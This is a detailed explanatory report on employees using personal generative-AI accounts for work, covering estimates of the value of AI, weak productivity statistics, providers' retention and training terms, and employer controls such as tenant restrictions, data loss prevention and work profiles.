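Economists try to measure these benefits as consumer surplus, the value that people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson put the surplus from generative AI in the US at about $97 billion for 2024. They compare this with roughly $7 billion in US revenue for the main providers, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). Collis calculates the surplus as 82.3 million users × $98 a month × 12 months.

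The monthly value comes from an experiment in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026). Researchers asked each participant whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for one randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The share who refused at each sum gives a demand curve. The area under the curve, up to $500, is the average value of a month's access, and the sum at which half would accept is the median.

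| US adults who use generative AI | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of a month's access | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The average is many times the median because a minority value AI very highly. In March 2026, about 12% refused even $500 to give up a month's access, while half of users would have accepted about the price of a lunch. The total may be too low because the calculation counts those who refused $500 as valuing access at exactly that amount, or too high because people answered a hypothetical question in an online survey. The 2024 and July 2025 estimates both use $98, so the rise from $97 billion to $116 billion reflects only the larger number of users. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that individual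 valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026.

GDP counts subscriptions at the price people pay, and most users pay nothing, so it leaves out nearly all of this value. The value is also not a return to employers, because it goes to the users.

Mixed use makes it hard to separate the value consumers get from AI from productivity gains at work. Almost half of the participants in March 2026 used AI for work, and they valued it about $9 a month more at the median than the others did, even after the researchers adjusted for how often people used it and other differences. The offer covered all AI tools, so people who rely on an assistant for their jobs would have considered that use as well as their personal use. Part of the $172 billion therefore reflects how much workers value being able to do their paid work more easily. Adding the full amount to an estimate of productivity gains at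 work could count the same benefit twice.

### Do personal tools give better returns?

The best-known claim that employees' own tools outperform their employers' comes from Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed over 300 public AI projects. They report that 40% of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, while workers from over 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work. They conclude that this use "often delivers better ROI than formal initiatives", where ROI is return on investment, the gain from a project relative to its cost.

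The 90% is the share of companies where some workers use such tools. Fortune (2025) reported it that way, but one of the study's own charts presents it as 90% of *employees*, which is a much stronger claim. The two percentages also don't show that the remaining companies were hostile to AI, because some may have provided an assistant through other software.

The claim about returns has little support. Challapally and colleagues give no measured return for personal tools where they make the claim, and their evidence is mainly that people liked the tools. A corporate lawyer, for example, preferred ChatGPT for first drafts to a contract-analysis tool that had cost her firm $50,000. They judge formal projects by whether those projects had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. They also write elsewhere that tools like ChatGPT mainly help individuals and do not improve profits,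 so personal tools would look much worse by that standard.

The failure rate of formal projects also depends on which organisations are counted. Challapally and colleagues write that 95% of organisations get zero return. By their figures, 60% had evaluated specialised AI systems, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had succeeded. So 40% had never evaluated such a system, and a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. The group also recommends NANDA, its own project for connecting AI agents, as part of the solution.

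ROI is awkward to calculate for a personal account. If the employee pays, the employer spends nothing, so any benefit is an infinite return. The figure would be meaningful only if it included the employee's subscription, the time spent checking the assistant's output, and the risk to the employer's information.

### What Gartner's 1.7 measures

Gartner (2026) surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries in the first quarter of 2026. Of those with access to their company's AI, 88% also used personal AI tools for business tasks. People who used both were 1.7 times as likely to report significant time savings as those who used only the company's tools. It doesn't follow that personal tools save time or that the company's tools are poor.

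People who use AI a lot are likely to have more tools and to save more time. Suppose that 60% of heavy users and 20% of light users report significant savings, whichever tools they use. If 70% of the people with both company and personal tools are heavy users, 48% of that group will report significant savings. If only 20% of the people with company tools alone are heavy users, 28% of that group will. People with both kinds of tool would then be 1.7 times as likely to report significant savings, even though the personal tools had no effect.

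Gartner's release does not give the two percentages behind the ratio, which could be 17% and 10% or 85% and 50%. The comparison group is also small, since only 12% of people with company AI used nothing else. In its Australian results, Gartner (2026) reports a ratio of 2.2 from 574 respondents. Of these, 38% had to use AI in their jobs. In that group, 85% had company tools, and 86% of those with company tools also used personal ones. If Gartner compared only people who had to use AI, the comparison includes around 30 people who used company tools alone.

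The 88% is hard to reconcile with Netskope's network data, in which about 15% of people with a managed account also used a personal one. Netskope misses phones and home computers, while Gartner probably counts anyone who has ever used a personal tool for a business task.

Figures for time saved are also employees' own estimates, and the developers in METR's first trial misjudged theirs badly. METR (2026) notes that surveys have tended to show larger gains than field experiments, though it is difficult to tell how much the survey results are inflated. In Gartner's survey, 19% reported saving no time.

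### From 80% per task to minutes a day

Anthropic's first productivity study makes one of the boldest claims by a provider, that Claude cuts task time by about 80%. The average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, so the saving is about 67 minutes. Someone who did one such task every working day would save 14% of an eight-hour day. American workers who use AI report saving about 5.5% of their working time, or 26 minutes a day, and even that may be too high.

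Several things could explain the difference. Claude estimated the time from the conversation alone, so, as Anthropic acknowledges, the figure leaves out checking the answer, correcting it and pasting it into a document. The comparison is with a professional who starts from nothing, while a real employee might have adapted last month's report in 20 minutes. People also ask an assistant to do tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which saves them no time. And the sample came from consumer plans, where a saved hour may belong to a student or someone planning a holiday.

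Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded durations. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. This is a respectable result, but it only supports Claude's estimates of how long tasks take without AI in one occupation, and is little evidence of how much time AI saves.

In Anthropic's newer survey, 86% of respondents said that AI made their work faster. The company excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period, so the figure describes fairly regular Claude users. It probably leaves out most people who found Claude useless, since they would have stopped using it.

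### What a sound claim states

An employer could learn very little from the claim that "AI makes our client team 10% more productive," even if it is true. The table lists what Hanneke's firm would have to report to check the claim, with invented results.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Client queries resolved per hour, minus those that staff had to reopen |
| People and period | 200 client managers, March to June |
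| Comparison | A randomly chosen half received a licence |
| Work use of AI on *any* account | 90% with a licence, 40% without |
| Hours | Hours actually worked, including evenings at home |
| Private use | Not counted as output or as time saved at work |
| Result, with its uncertainty | 5% higher with a licence, plausible range 2% to 8% |
| Effect on people who used AI because of the licence | 10%, plausible range 4% to 16% |
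| Who measured it | The firm, with no payment from the provider |

If the firm could measure only time saved, it would need to say so, and say what people did with the time.

The 40% is the hardest figure to fill in, because the firm has to ask people whether they do company work on accounts it does not manage and perhaps does not allow. They have little reason to answer truthfully unless the survey is anonymous and nobody gets into trouble for saying yes.

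## What happens to an employer's information in a personal account?

When employees don't tell their employer about their personal AI accounts, the employer can't know which of its documents those accounts contain. What happens to the documents depends on the provider's terms, on settings the employee may never have looked at, and on what the employee does with the chat afterwards.

Suppose Hanneke has a ChatGPT Plus account, and one evening she uploads a client's supply contract to it and asks for a summary. The PDF contains the volumes the client orders, the prices it pays and a 12% discount that other clients don't get.

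### Storage

The contract is now part of a chat that stays in her account until she deletes it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, archiving the chat doesn't change this, and ChatGPT may also save the file separately in an area called Library. The Mac app stores uploads in the cloud under the user's account, so using it wouldn't have kept the contract on her own computer (OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?*). OpenAI says a limited number of its staff and contractors may read a user's content to investigate abuse, give support, deal with legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve the models.

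If she had used the firm's workspace, OpenAI would still have held a copy of the chat and the file, but the firm would have had a contract with OpenAI covering it. On the Enterprise plan, the firm could also have set how long OpenAI kept them.

### Training

On the Free, Plus and Pro plans, OpenAI may train its models on chats unless the user turns off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting (OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*). That list omits the Go plan, but OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* covers its services for individuals in general, so the same probably applies to Go. OpenAI does not train on content from Business and Enterprise workspaces by default.

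Opting out protects only new conversations, so Hanneke would have had to do it before she uploaded the contract. Even then, clicking the thumbs-up under the summary would have allowed OpenAI to use the whole conversation. Codex has a separate setting for the extra context it gathers from a user's coding environments. On a personal account, OpenAI may also use some sessions under Trusted Access, a programme for sensitive work such as cybersecurity, to improve its models even if the user has opted out.

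Training on the contract would probably not reveal it to anyone. Microsoft says that models learn general relationships in language and are not meant to memorise particular conversations. That is mostly right, though models do memorise some text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce passages word for word more often when those passages appear many times in the training data, so a contract that one person uploads once is unlikely to be memorised. However, providers' filters concentrate on personal information, which does not include prices, so a filter could remove the name of the client's buyer and leave the 12%.

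Anthropic's 2025 change to its terms shows how quickly an employer's assumptions about personal accounts can go out of date. Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic trained on ordinary chats from personal Claude accounts only if users had explicitly allowed it. It then required everyone on the Free, Pro and Max plans to choose by 8 October 2025 whether to allow training if they wanted to keep using Claude (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). Anthropic presents this as giving users a choice, but Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may now use the chats of anyone who doesn't disable the setting.

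Anthropic also extended retention from 30 days to five years for users who allow training. The new terms covered new chats and old ones that users resumed, so they applied to an old conversation about a client once an employee reopened it. An employer that had found Claude's consumer terms acceptable that spring would have needed to read them again by October, but the pop-up announcing the change went to employees.

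### The terms in December 2026

| Account | Training by default? | How long the provider keeps chats | Who can delete them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | Yes, unless the user turns it off | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | The user |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise | No | Until deleted, then up to 30 days; Enterprise can set a time limit | The member and, on Enterprise, the employer |
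| Claude Free, Pro, Max | Yes, unless the user declines | Until deleted, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in training data if the user allows training | The user |
| Claude Team, Enterprise | No | Until deleted, then up to 30 days; Enterprise can set a limit of 30 days or more | The member, or an owner through Anthropic's support staff |
| Gemini, personal account | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours with the setting off | The user, except chats that human reviewers have seen |
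| Copilot app, personal account | No | No fixed period in Microsoft's notice on chat history | The user |

All four providers keep some data longer than these normal periods. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives two years for chats that its systems flag as breaking its usage policy, and up to seven years for the scores its safety systems assign to them. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same periods for business customers, so a managed account does not shorten them.

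Google's exception matters more to employers because it doesn't depend on anyone breaking a rule. Human reviewers read some Gemini chats to improve the service. Google keeps those chats for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if she deletes her history. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* therefore asks people not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. The angry client email that Hanneke pasted into Gemini on the train could be in one of the chats they read.

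Copilot currently has two sets of consumer terms. Microsoft does not train its foundation models on prompts, answers or files from the version it released on 18 August 2026 (Microsoft). In the older app, it may train on conversations unless the user opts out, and it stores them for 18 months. Two colleagues who paste the same document into Copilot on their personal accounts may be covered by different terms if only one of them has updated the app.

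### Memory and connected apps

ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, files in Library and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Months after uploading the contract, Hanneke might ask what discount a new client could reasonably expect, and the answer might start from 12%. If she pastes that answer into an email, one client's terms will have influenced another's offer without her noticing. The same could happen after she moves to a competitor and takes her account with her.

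In the company's workspace this would matter less. The memory would stay there when she left, and the workspace's owners could restrict the feature.

Once a user links an outside service, Claude can send it the user's inputs and Claude's own answers and instructions to read a file or send a message (ThePrint). That service handles what it receives under its own terms. Anthropic does not train on raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, but it may do so if someone copies that content into the conversation (Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*). Pasting a paragraph from a contract can therefore expose it to training in a way that connecting the folder it came from does not.

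### Shared links

If Hanneke wants a colleague to see the summary, she may send him a link to the chat. Anyone with a link from a personal account can open and forward it. She can't limit the link to named people or give it an expiry date, and the shared chat can include the files she uploaded (OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*). If she shares the chat from the company's workspace, only its eligible members can open the link, and Enterprise administrators can turn sharing off.

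Workspace links also have a drawback, because they may include messages she adds to the chat later. A link from a personal account shows the chat as it was when she created or updated the link. If she later asked in the same workspace chat how to request a pay rise, her colleague might read that too.

In the summer of 2025, Google searches turned up thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations because their owners had ticked a box that made them discoverable. OpenAI withdrew the option and now says it does not intend search engines to index shared pages. That lowers the chance of strangers finding a chat by accident, but a recipient can still pass the link on.

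### Deletion and departure

Suppose the client ends the contract and asks Hanneke's firm to delete its documents. The firm can empty its own folders, but it has to ask Hanneke to delete the copy in ChatGPT, and no single button removes everything.

| If Hanneke | What can remain |
|---|---|
| Archives the chat | The chat, the file and any memory of them |
| Deletes the chat | A file saved in Library, and a saved memory |
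| Deletes a shared link | The original chat, and copies that recipients have saved |
| Disconnects an app | Chats that already used the app's content |
| Turns off training | All her chats, and any model already trained on them |

OpenAI schedules deleted chats for permanent removal within 30 days, but it may keep them longer for security or legal reasons, or if it has already unlinked them from the user's account. A conscientious employee could work through the whole table, but her employer would have to rely on her word that she had done so.

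A firm can close an employee's company account the day she leaves. OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace* states that Business workspaces keep a former member's chats indefinitely and Enterprise workspaces keep them for as long as the workspace's policy requires. Her projects pass to a workspace owner, who can't see her conversations in them. Claude's business plans work similarly. Colleagues lose access even to chats she shared with them, but the workspace's main owner can still export her data (Anthropic's *What happens to a user's data when they are removed*).

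Nothing happens to her personal account. She keeps the contract, the summary and whatever ChatGPT has saved in its memory, and only she can hand over work that the firm might need. If she told the assistant why the client got its discount, that chat may be the only written record of the reason. Her employer's main chance of recovering it is if she signed up with her work email address, because OpenAI may transfer such accounts to the employer.

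### What agents add

Hanneke decides which documents to upload to a chatbot, but when she gives an agent a task, the agent may decide which documents to read. OpenAI brought ChatGPT Work, an agent that can read files and act in connected apps, to personal plans in July 2026. Its desktop app is available on every plan, including the free one.

Suppose an employee asks an AI agent with access to her work files to find everything the firm has promised a client since January. It might open the client's folder, her email and a spreadsheet that lists the prices of forty other clients. Later she could say what she had asked for, but perhaps not which files had reached OpenAI. Her employer would first have to reconstruct what the agent had opened, whereas if she had pasted in a contract, it would have only that document to investigate.

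Browser agents can collect more than documents. Google lists cookies containing website login information, screen captures and page content among the data that Gemini may collect, and advises users to monitor Gemini's browsing closely. If a Claude user allows training, Anthropic may train on data from Claude for Chrome, its browser tool. Anthropic revised its consumer privacy policy in July 2026 partly to explain what Claude exchanges with outside services during longer tasks (*Updates to our Privacy Policy*).

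ChatGPT can also run tasks on a schedule or when something happens in a connected app. OpenAI turns off app-triggered tasks by default in Enterprise workspaces, but no administrator can block them on a personal account. Users can share a task through a link that leaves out results, files and passwords but includes the full instructions. If the instructions were "Every Friday, check whether the client has accepted the 12% discount", anyone who opened the link would learn about the discount. Deleting the conversation pauses the task, but the link still works.

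The agent can generally reach only what Hanneke's own logins allow, and an employer can block some connections to its systems. Closing her company login when she leaves the firm would also cut the agent off from the firm's files, but it would not remove the information the agent had already copied into her account.

### A court order that depended on the plan

In May 2025, in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most business customers of OpenAI's programming interface (API). It did not cover Enterprise, Edu (the plan for universities), or API customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from keeping their data (*How Long Does ChatGPT Remember My Data?*). OpenAI told customers that the order did not change whether it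 trained on their chats.

If Hanneke had uploaded the contract in May 2025 and deleted the chat in June, OpenAI would have had to keep a copy that she could no longer see. This requirement did not cover Enterprise workspaces, but it did cover Team, now called Business, even though employers administered that plan too.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the logs it had already saved. Wang later ordered it to give the newspaper and other plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI said the sample contained no chats from its business plans. As with training, removing those details would not necessarily remove a client's prices.

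### Exposure and harm

All of this is exposure, meaning that people outside the firm hold its information or could get it. Harm occurs only if something further happens, such as a competitor reading the contract or a client leaving because of the exposure. The best-known incidents are cases of exposure.

In early 2023, according to South Korean press reports, engineers at Samsung's semiconductor business entered confidential material into ChatGPT three times within about 20 days of getting permission to use it. Two pasted in program code to have it checked or improved, and a third submitted a recorded meeting to have it turned into minutes. In May, Samsung banned generative AI tools on company devices, partly because it could not easily retrieve or delete data on other companies' servers. The reports did not show that anyone outside OpenAI had obtained the code. Samsung's staff had no managed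 version of ChatGPT to use, because OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT Enterprise until that August.

In a more recent case, Politico reported in January 2026 that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. CISA helps protect US government networks. None of the documents were classified, but some were marked "for official use only". The uploads set off automatic security alerts, and officials reviewed whether they had harmed government security. Politico did not report the review's conclusion or any resulting loss. The agency said that Gottumukkala had permission and had used the tool only briefly. If so, this was not shadow AI, but having permission did not make the documents any less exposed.

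The lack of proven losses is only mildly reassuring. A rival who learned a client's discount would have no reason to reveal the source, and firms rarely publicise their leaks. Uploading a document may also break a promise of confidentiality even if nobody reads it.

The most quoted estimate of harm comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, which covers 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. On average, breaches cost $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of shadow AI than at those with little or none, a difference equal to about 15% of the overall average of $4.44 million. IBM sells security software and consulting, so it benefits if companies take the figure as the cost of not controlling shadow AI.

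The figure is a correlation, and other differences between the organisations could explain it. Suppose a breach costs $6 million at a large firm and $3 million at a small one, whatever AI their staff use. If 60% of the organisations with a lot of shadow AI were large, compared with 38% of the others, the average costs would be $4.80 million and $4.14 million, a gap of $660,000 due to size alone. Weak security could have a similar effect, because a firm that doesn't know which AI tools its staff use may also take longer to notice an intruder.

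IBM also reports that 20% of the organisations had a breach involving shadow AI. This is closer to evidence of harm, but it does not show how likely such a breach is at an ordinary firm, because every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach.

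## How can employers control the boundary, and do the controls work?

To keep its information out of personal accounts, an employer can put controls on the login, the network, the device or its file storage. Suppose Hanneke wants to know which clients could tolerate a price rise. At her desk, she asks ChatGPT through her own Plus account on the company laptop, pasting in a spreadsheet of forty clients' prices and volumes. On the train home, she asks Gemini the same question on her private phone, typing in one client's price from memory.

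| Control | How it works | The paste on the laptop | The question on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sign-on | One company login opens all the approved services | No effect | No effect |
| Tenant restriction | The company's network names the permitted workspace, and the service refuses other accounts | Stops it | No effect |
| Data loss prevention (DLP) | Software looks for sensitive content as it leaves the device | May log it, warn her or stop it | No effect |
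| Work profile | A phone keeps work apps apart from private ones | Does not apply | Can stop her copying from a work app, but not typing |
| App permissions | Administrators decide which outside apps may open company files | No effect on pasting | No effect |

Two of the five controls can stop the paste, and none can stop the typed question.

### Company logins

With single sign-on, an employee uses one login for all the company's services, and the firm can cut off her access to all of them when she leaves. The firm sees only the sign-ins that use this login. Hanneke opened her Plus account with a private email address, so the firm never sees her sign-ins to it.

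An employer can also prove to OpenAI that it owns an email domain. OpenAI's *Managing your tenant in Admin Console* explains that automatic account creation then adds people to the company's workspace when they sign in with an address from that domain, even if the firm doesn't use single sign-on. The setting is on by default for the first workspace of a new Enterprise customer, and each person it adds takes up a seat that the employer pays for. It affects employees who try ChatGPT with their work address, and they were probably not hiding their use.

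Employers can also restrict their own workspace. OpenAI's *IP Allowlisting for ChatGPT* describes a setting that makes an Enterprise workspace refuse every request from outside approved networks, even from someone with a valid login. This keeps out a thief with a stolen password. It would also keep out Hanneke on the train, unless her phone connected through the company's network. Her free Gemini account would still open. A firm that limits its own assistant to approved networks therefore gives people a reason to use a personal one elsewhere.

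### Tenant restrictions

A firm can't keep out personal ChatGPT accounts by blocking ChatGPT's web address, because its own workspace has the same address. Tenant restrictions get round this. ("Tenant" is the industry's word for one customer's separate part of an online service.) They work in four steps:

1. The laptop sends its web traffic through a proxy, a server that the company runs or rents between its devices and the internet.
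2. The proxy decrypts the traffic. It can do this because the company has installed its own security certificate on the laptop.
3. The proxy adds a line to the request, called a header, that names the permitted workspace. It then encrypts the request again and sends it on.
4. The service compares the user's account with this label and refuses the request if they don't match.

The company supplies the label and the provider refuses access based on it, so the method works only with services that read such labels. The four big providers do, according to OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise*, Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions*, Google's *Block access to consumer accounts* and Microsoft's documentation.

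| Service | What the label says | What the service refuses | Gap or side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | IDs of the permitted workspaces | All other workspaces, including personal ones | Use without logging in needs a separate block |
| Claude | IDs of the permitted organisations | All other accounts, on the web, in the apps and through the programming interface | Only Enterprise plans and developer organisations can use it |
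| Google services | Permitted email domains | Sign-in with any other account | Private Gmail stops working; use without signing in may continue |
| Microsoft services | Refuse personal accounts | Sign-in to consumer services | Hotmail, OneDrive and Xbox.com stop working too |

Microsoft's label goes to its login page, so the proxy only has to decrypt sign-in traffic. But the restriction covers every service behind that login, so staff would also lose access to personal Hotmail. Adam Fowler IT's *Microsoft says use Tenant Restrictions to block personal Copilot access* (2026), an administrator's account of a test, notes that Microsoft offers no way to apply the restriction to Copilot alone or to particular staff.

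The test followed the merger of Microsoft's work and personal Copilot apps. Microsoft (2026) told administrators that they could still limit personal accounts with tenant restrictions. But personal Copilot had also become available at the work version's web address, so blocking the old consumer address no longer kept it out. Blocking the shared address isn't a good answer either. Microsoft advises against using network blocks to manage its work Copilot, which is so closely integrated with programs such as Outlook that a block can make them fail.

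Employees see different things depending on the assistant. ChatGPT silently hides forbidden workspaces as long as the user has a permitted one, so Hanneke would see her company chats but not her Plus account. Claude displays an error telling the user to contact the IT administrator. Google's page names the refused account and lists the permitted domains. In the Copilot test, the personal account failed with generic errors and repeated password requests, and the administrator thought this looked more like a fault than a deliberate block. An employee who takes it for a fault may well use her phone instead.

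Employees can get round a tenant restriction in several ways. A technically skilled employee could add her own label naming a different workspace, so Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all tell administrators to have the proxy overwrite or prevent it. ChatGPT's desktop and phone apps accept only certificates on a built-in list. This protects against eavesdropping but also shuts out the company's proxy. The firm can add its certificate to the list on devices it manages. Otherwise it can block the apps' addresses, but that also stops employees from using the apps with company accounts. Microsoft's Android apps don't accept the proxy's certificate by default, so the restriction doesn't work in them.

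A laptop at home is also outside the control if its traffic doesn't pass through the proxy. Microsoft's *Set up tenant restrictions v2* lists two methods that travel with the device: a network client that labels all traffic and a setting on company-owned Windows computers. A managed browser can do part of the job, since Microsoft describes an Edge policy that adds Google's label without a proxy. None of these covers a private phone on a mobile connection.

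A tenant restriction also does not filter by content. It would block Hanneke's pumpkin recipe in a personal account but allow a spreadsheet of colleagues' salaries in the company's workspace. The firm would still have to block each assistant whose maker offers no such label.

### Data loss prevention

Data loss prevention (DLP) software runs in the browser or on the laptop and checks text and files as someone pastes or uploads them. Some content, such as a payment card number, is easy to recognise by its format. The software can also compare text with documents the firm has indexed, or look for a "confidential" label on a file. When it finds a match, it logs the event, warns the employee or blocks the transfer, depending on the firm's rules.

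Hanneke's spreadsheet is a hard case because a price of €1.84 has no distinctive format, and a label on the file may not carry over to cells she copies from it. The software would probably recognise the data only if the firm had indexed its price list.

Stricter rules catch more confidential text but also produce more false alarms. Suppose a firm's staff paste text into AI assistants 10,000 times a month, and 100 of those pastes contain confidential information. Software that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest produces 585 alerts, of which 495 are mistakes. Blocking every flagged paste would interrupt harmless work 495 times a month, while only logging them would let the 90 confidential pastes through. A warning lets the employee decide, but she may not know the rule even though she knows what she is pasting.

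The best evidence on DLP in use is thin. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 32 managers at 27 operators of communications, energy and water services between December 2025 and April 2026. One operator reported more than 1,300 DLP alerts in a month, but that count doesn't show how many alerts were real or how much got through. One manager said that DLP worked only "to some extent", and another pointed out that people can always photograph the screen. Monitoring did uncover incidents that the operators might otherwise have missed, including large numbers of documents going into ChatGPT at one operator.

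Software that watches a company laptop can also see private questions typed there, such as Hanneke's about a career in logistics.

Agents are harder to monitor than chats. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, explain that network monitoring can show an encrypted connection to an AI service but not which program opened it, and shows nothing when a model runs on the laptop itself. An agent also behaves like ordinary software that contacts a server and runs commands. They built a detector that scans Windows computers for other clues, such as settings files and the name of the service a program connects to. On one test computer, it identified the simulated agents in most runs, but scans found an intermittently active agent only about a third of the time, and an hourly scan could easily miss a five-minute job.

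### Phones

A work profile is a separate area on a phone with its own copies of the email, file and chat apps. The employer manages the profile and can wipe it when the employee leaves, while the owner controls the rest of the phone. The employer can block copying text or files out of the profile, and can install the company's assistant there to give employees a convenient alternative to consumer ones. For phones where tenant restrictions fail, Microsoft suggests a rule that lets its managed apps accept only the account that enrolled the device, so employees can't add personal accounts to them.

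Hanneke can still read a price in her work email, switch to the private side of the phone and type it into Gemini. Even without a phone, she could remember it until she got home. At that point the employer has no technical control, because the information is in her head and the employer doesn't control the device, the network or the account. But few people would retype the prices of forty clients, so a control that only blocks pasting still prevents most of the exposure in this example.

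### Permissions for connected apps

Pasting shares one document with an assistant, but connecting the assistant to the company's file store may give it access to thousands. Employers can best control such connections at the file store. If Hanneke tried to connect her personal ChatGPT account to SharePoint, the firm's Microsoft administrators could block the connection, because Microsoft lets them restrict which applications users may authorise.

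An agent inside a company workspace is limited both by what the employer has allowed and by what the employee could open herself. Administrators decide, for example, whether Google's Gemini app may use an employee's Gmail, Drive and Calendar. *RBAC Settings Recommendations for ChatGPT Edu*, a guide for universities, points out that enabling a connection in ChatGPT doesn't sign anyone in to the connected service, which can still refuse access.

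OpenAI also lets members of a company workspace use their ChatGPT accounts to sign in to other applications, unless the organisation has set a policy on this. Signing in only identifies the member. The application can read data or act for her only if the organisation permits it and she agrees. If an administrator later blocks sign-in, existing identity tokens can remain valid for up to an hour.

These permissions control access to a file at its source and stop applying once someone has exported it. Even if the firm refused every connection to SharePoint, it could still find the forty clients' prices in Hanneke's Plus account, because she had opened the spreadsheet legitimately and copied it.

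### A personal Copilot on company documents

Microsoft takes the opposite approach with personal Copilot subscriptions and lets employees use their own assistant on work files. The employer controls the data because protection depends on the work account used to open the file. The firm's record-keeping rules, confidentiality labels and web search setting continue to apply. If the firm has turned off web search for Hanneke, her personal subscription doesn't turn it back on.

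According to Microsoft, her subscription can help with the open document and draft new text from documents she refers to and has permission to open. Baroudi describes it as working only with the open document. An administrator who cares about the difference would have to test which description is right.

Administrators can stop employees from using a personal Copilot subscription on work files by disabling "Multiple account access to Copilot for work documents" in Microsoft's Cloud Policy service. Copilot then disappears from those files for people who rely on a personal subscription, or displays an error. Access is allowed unless an administrator disables the setting, which explains The Stack's headline, *Microsoft turns on shadow AI by default, says not to worry*. "Shadow AI" doesn't fit very well, since the employer keeps control of the data, but the complaint about the default is stronger.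 Some of the Australian operators had disabled bring-your-own-licence options.

The setting covers only documents opened with a work login. If Hanneke copies a paragraph from her presentation into the Copilot app while signed in with her personal account, Microsoft's consumer terms apply even if the setting is on. A tenant restriction against personal Microsoft accounts would prevent that on the company laptop. It would presumably also stop her subscription from working in PowerPoint there, so a firm that wants only one of these effects has to choose its controls carefully.

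### Whether to ban personal accounts

Security teams argue for a ban because some information must never leave the organisation, by law or because of a promise to a client, and a warning cannot recall a document that has already been sent. Early blocking may also prevent habits from forming. Among the 27 Australian operators, the only one that reported no shadow AI credited its early, comprehensive blocking of unapproved tools. None of the 27 rejected bans altogether, since all had blocked the Chinese assistant DeepSeek after government advice.

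Critics reply that people keep using AI where the employer can't see it. Goyal (2026), in *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure*, argues that bans increase security risks. Several of the Australian managers expected bans to push use onto private devices, where, as one put it, "we can't see it at all". The same objection applies to the operator that reported no shadow AI, because its managers could only report what they could observe. Canale and Soulis cite a model in which prohibition leaves about as much risk as baseline measures, but a result like that depends on how many people the model's makers assume will disobey.

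If a firm blocked personal accounts, staff would put some client documents through private devices instead. If it allowed the accounts but warned people, some staff would ignore the warnings. Measuring how often each happens would settle much of this dispute.

| | Documents still exposed | Documents the firm knows about |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings, which half the staff ignore | 50 | 50 |
| Ban, with 30% moving to private devices | 30 | 0 |
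| Ban, with 60% moving to private devices | 60 | 0 |

A ban reduces exposure more than a warning does if fewer people would switch to private devices under the ban than would ignore the warning. Even then, the firm loses the chance to ask someone to delete a document, or to learn which tool its staff lack. There seem to be no published measurements of how many people do either, and both numbers probably vary with the task. Large files are awkward to move to a phone, so a ban probably works better against uploads than against short questions.

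Security teams and critics of bans often have different information in mind, such as patient records in the first case and an email that needs a politer tone in the second. UCI Health, the hospital system of the University of California, Irvine, bases its rules on the type of data. Staff may enter patient information and other restricted data only into tools on an approved list. Putting such data into a personal tool may count as an unauthorised disclosure, even if they only want a sentence rephrased.

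### Supplying an assistant

Most of the Australian operators relied on supplying an approved assistant, usually Microsoft Copilot. One manager warned that staff will get AI tools anyway if their employer doesn't supply them. Supplying an assistant gives the employer a business contract and, depending on the plan, some control over storage and connections. The employer can also block personal accounts while still giving staff an assistant to use. Several operators restricted public assistants only after the replacement was ready.

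Employees may prefer another tool to the one their employer has approved. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells software and information to hospitals, surveyed more than 500 US healthcare workers in December 2025, and 17% admitted using unauthorised AI tools. Among the clinicians who had done so, 45% gave faster work as their main reason and 24% said that the tools worked better than the approved ones. A firm could address the complaint about quality by buying a better assistant, or sometimes by explaining what its current one can do. When staff at one Australian operator asked for ChatGPT or Claude, they learned that Copilot could run some of the same models.

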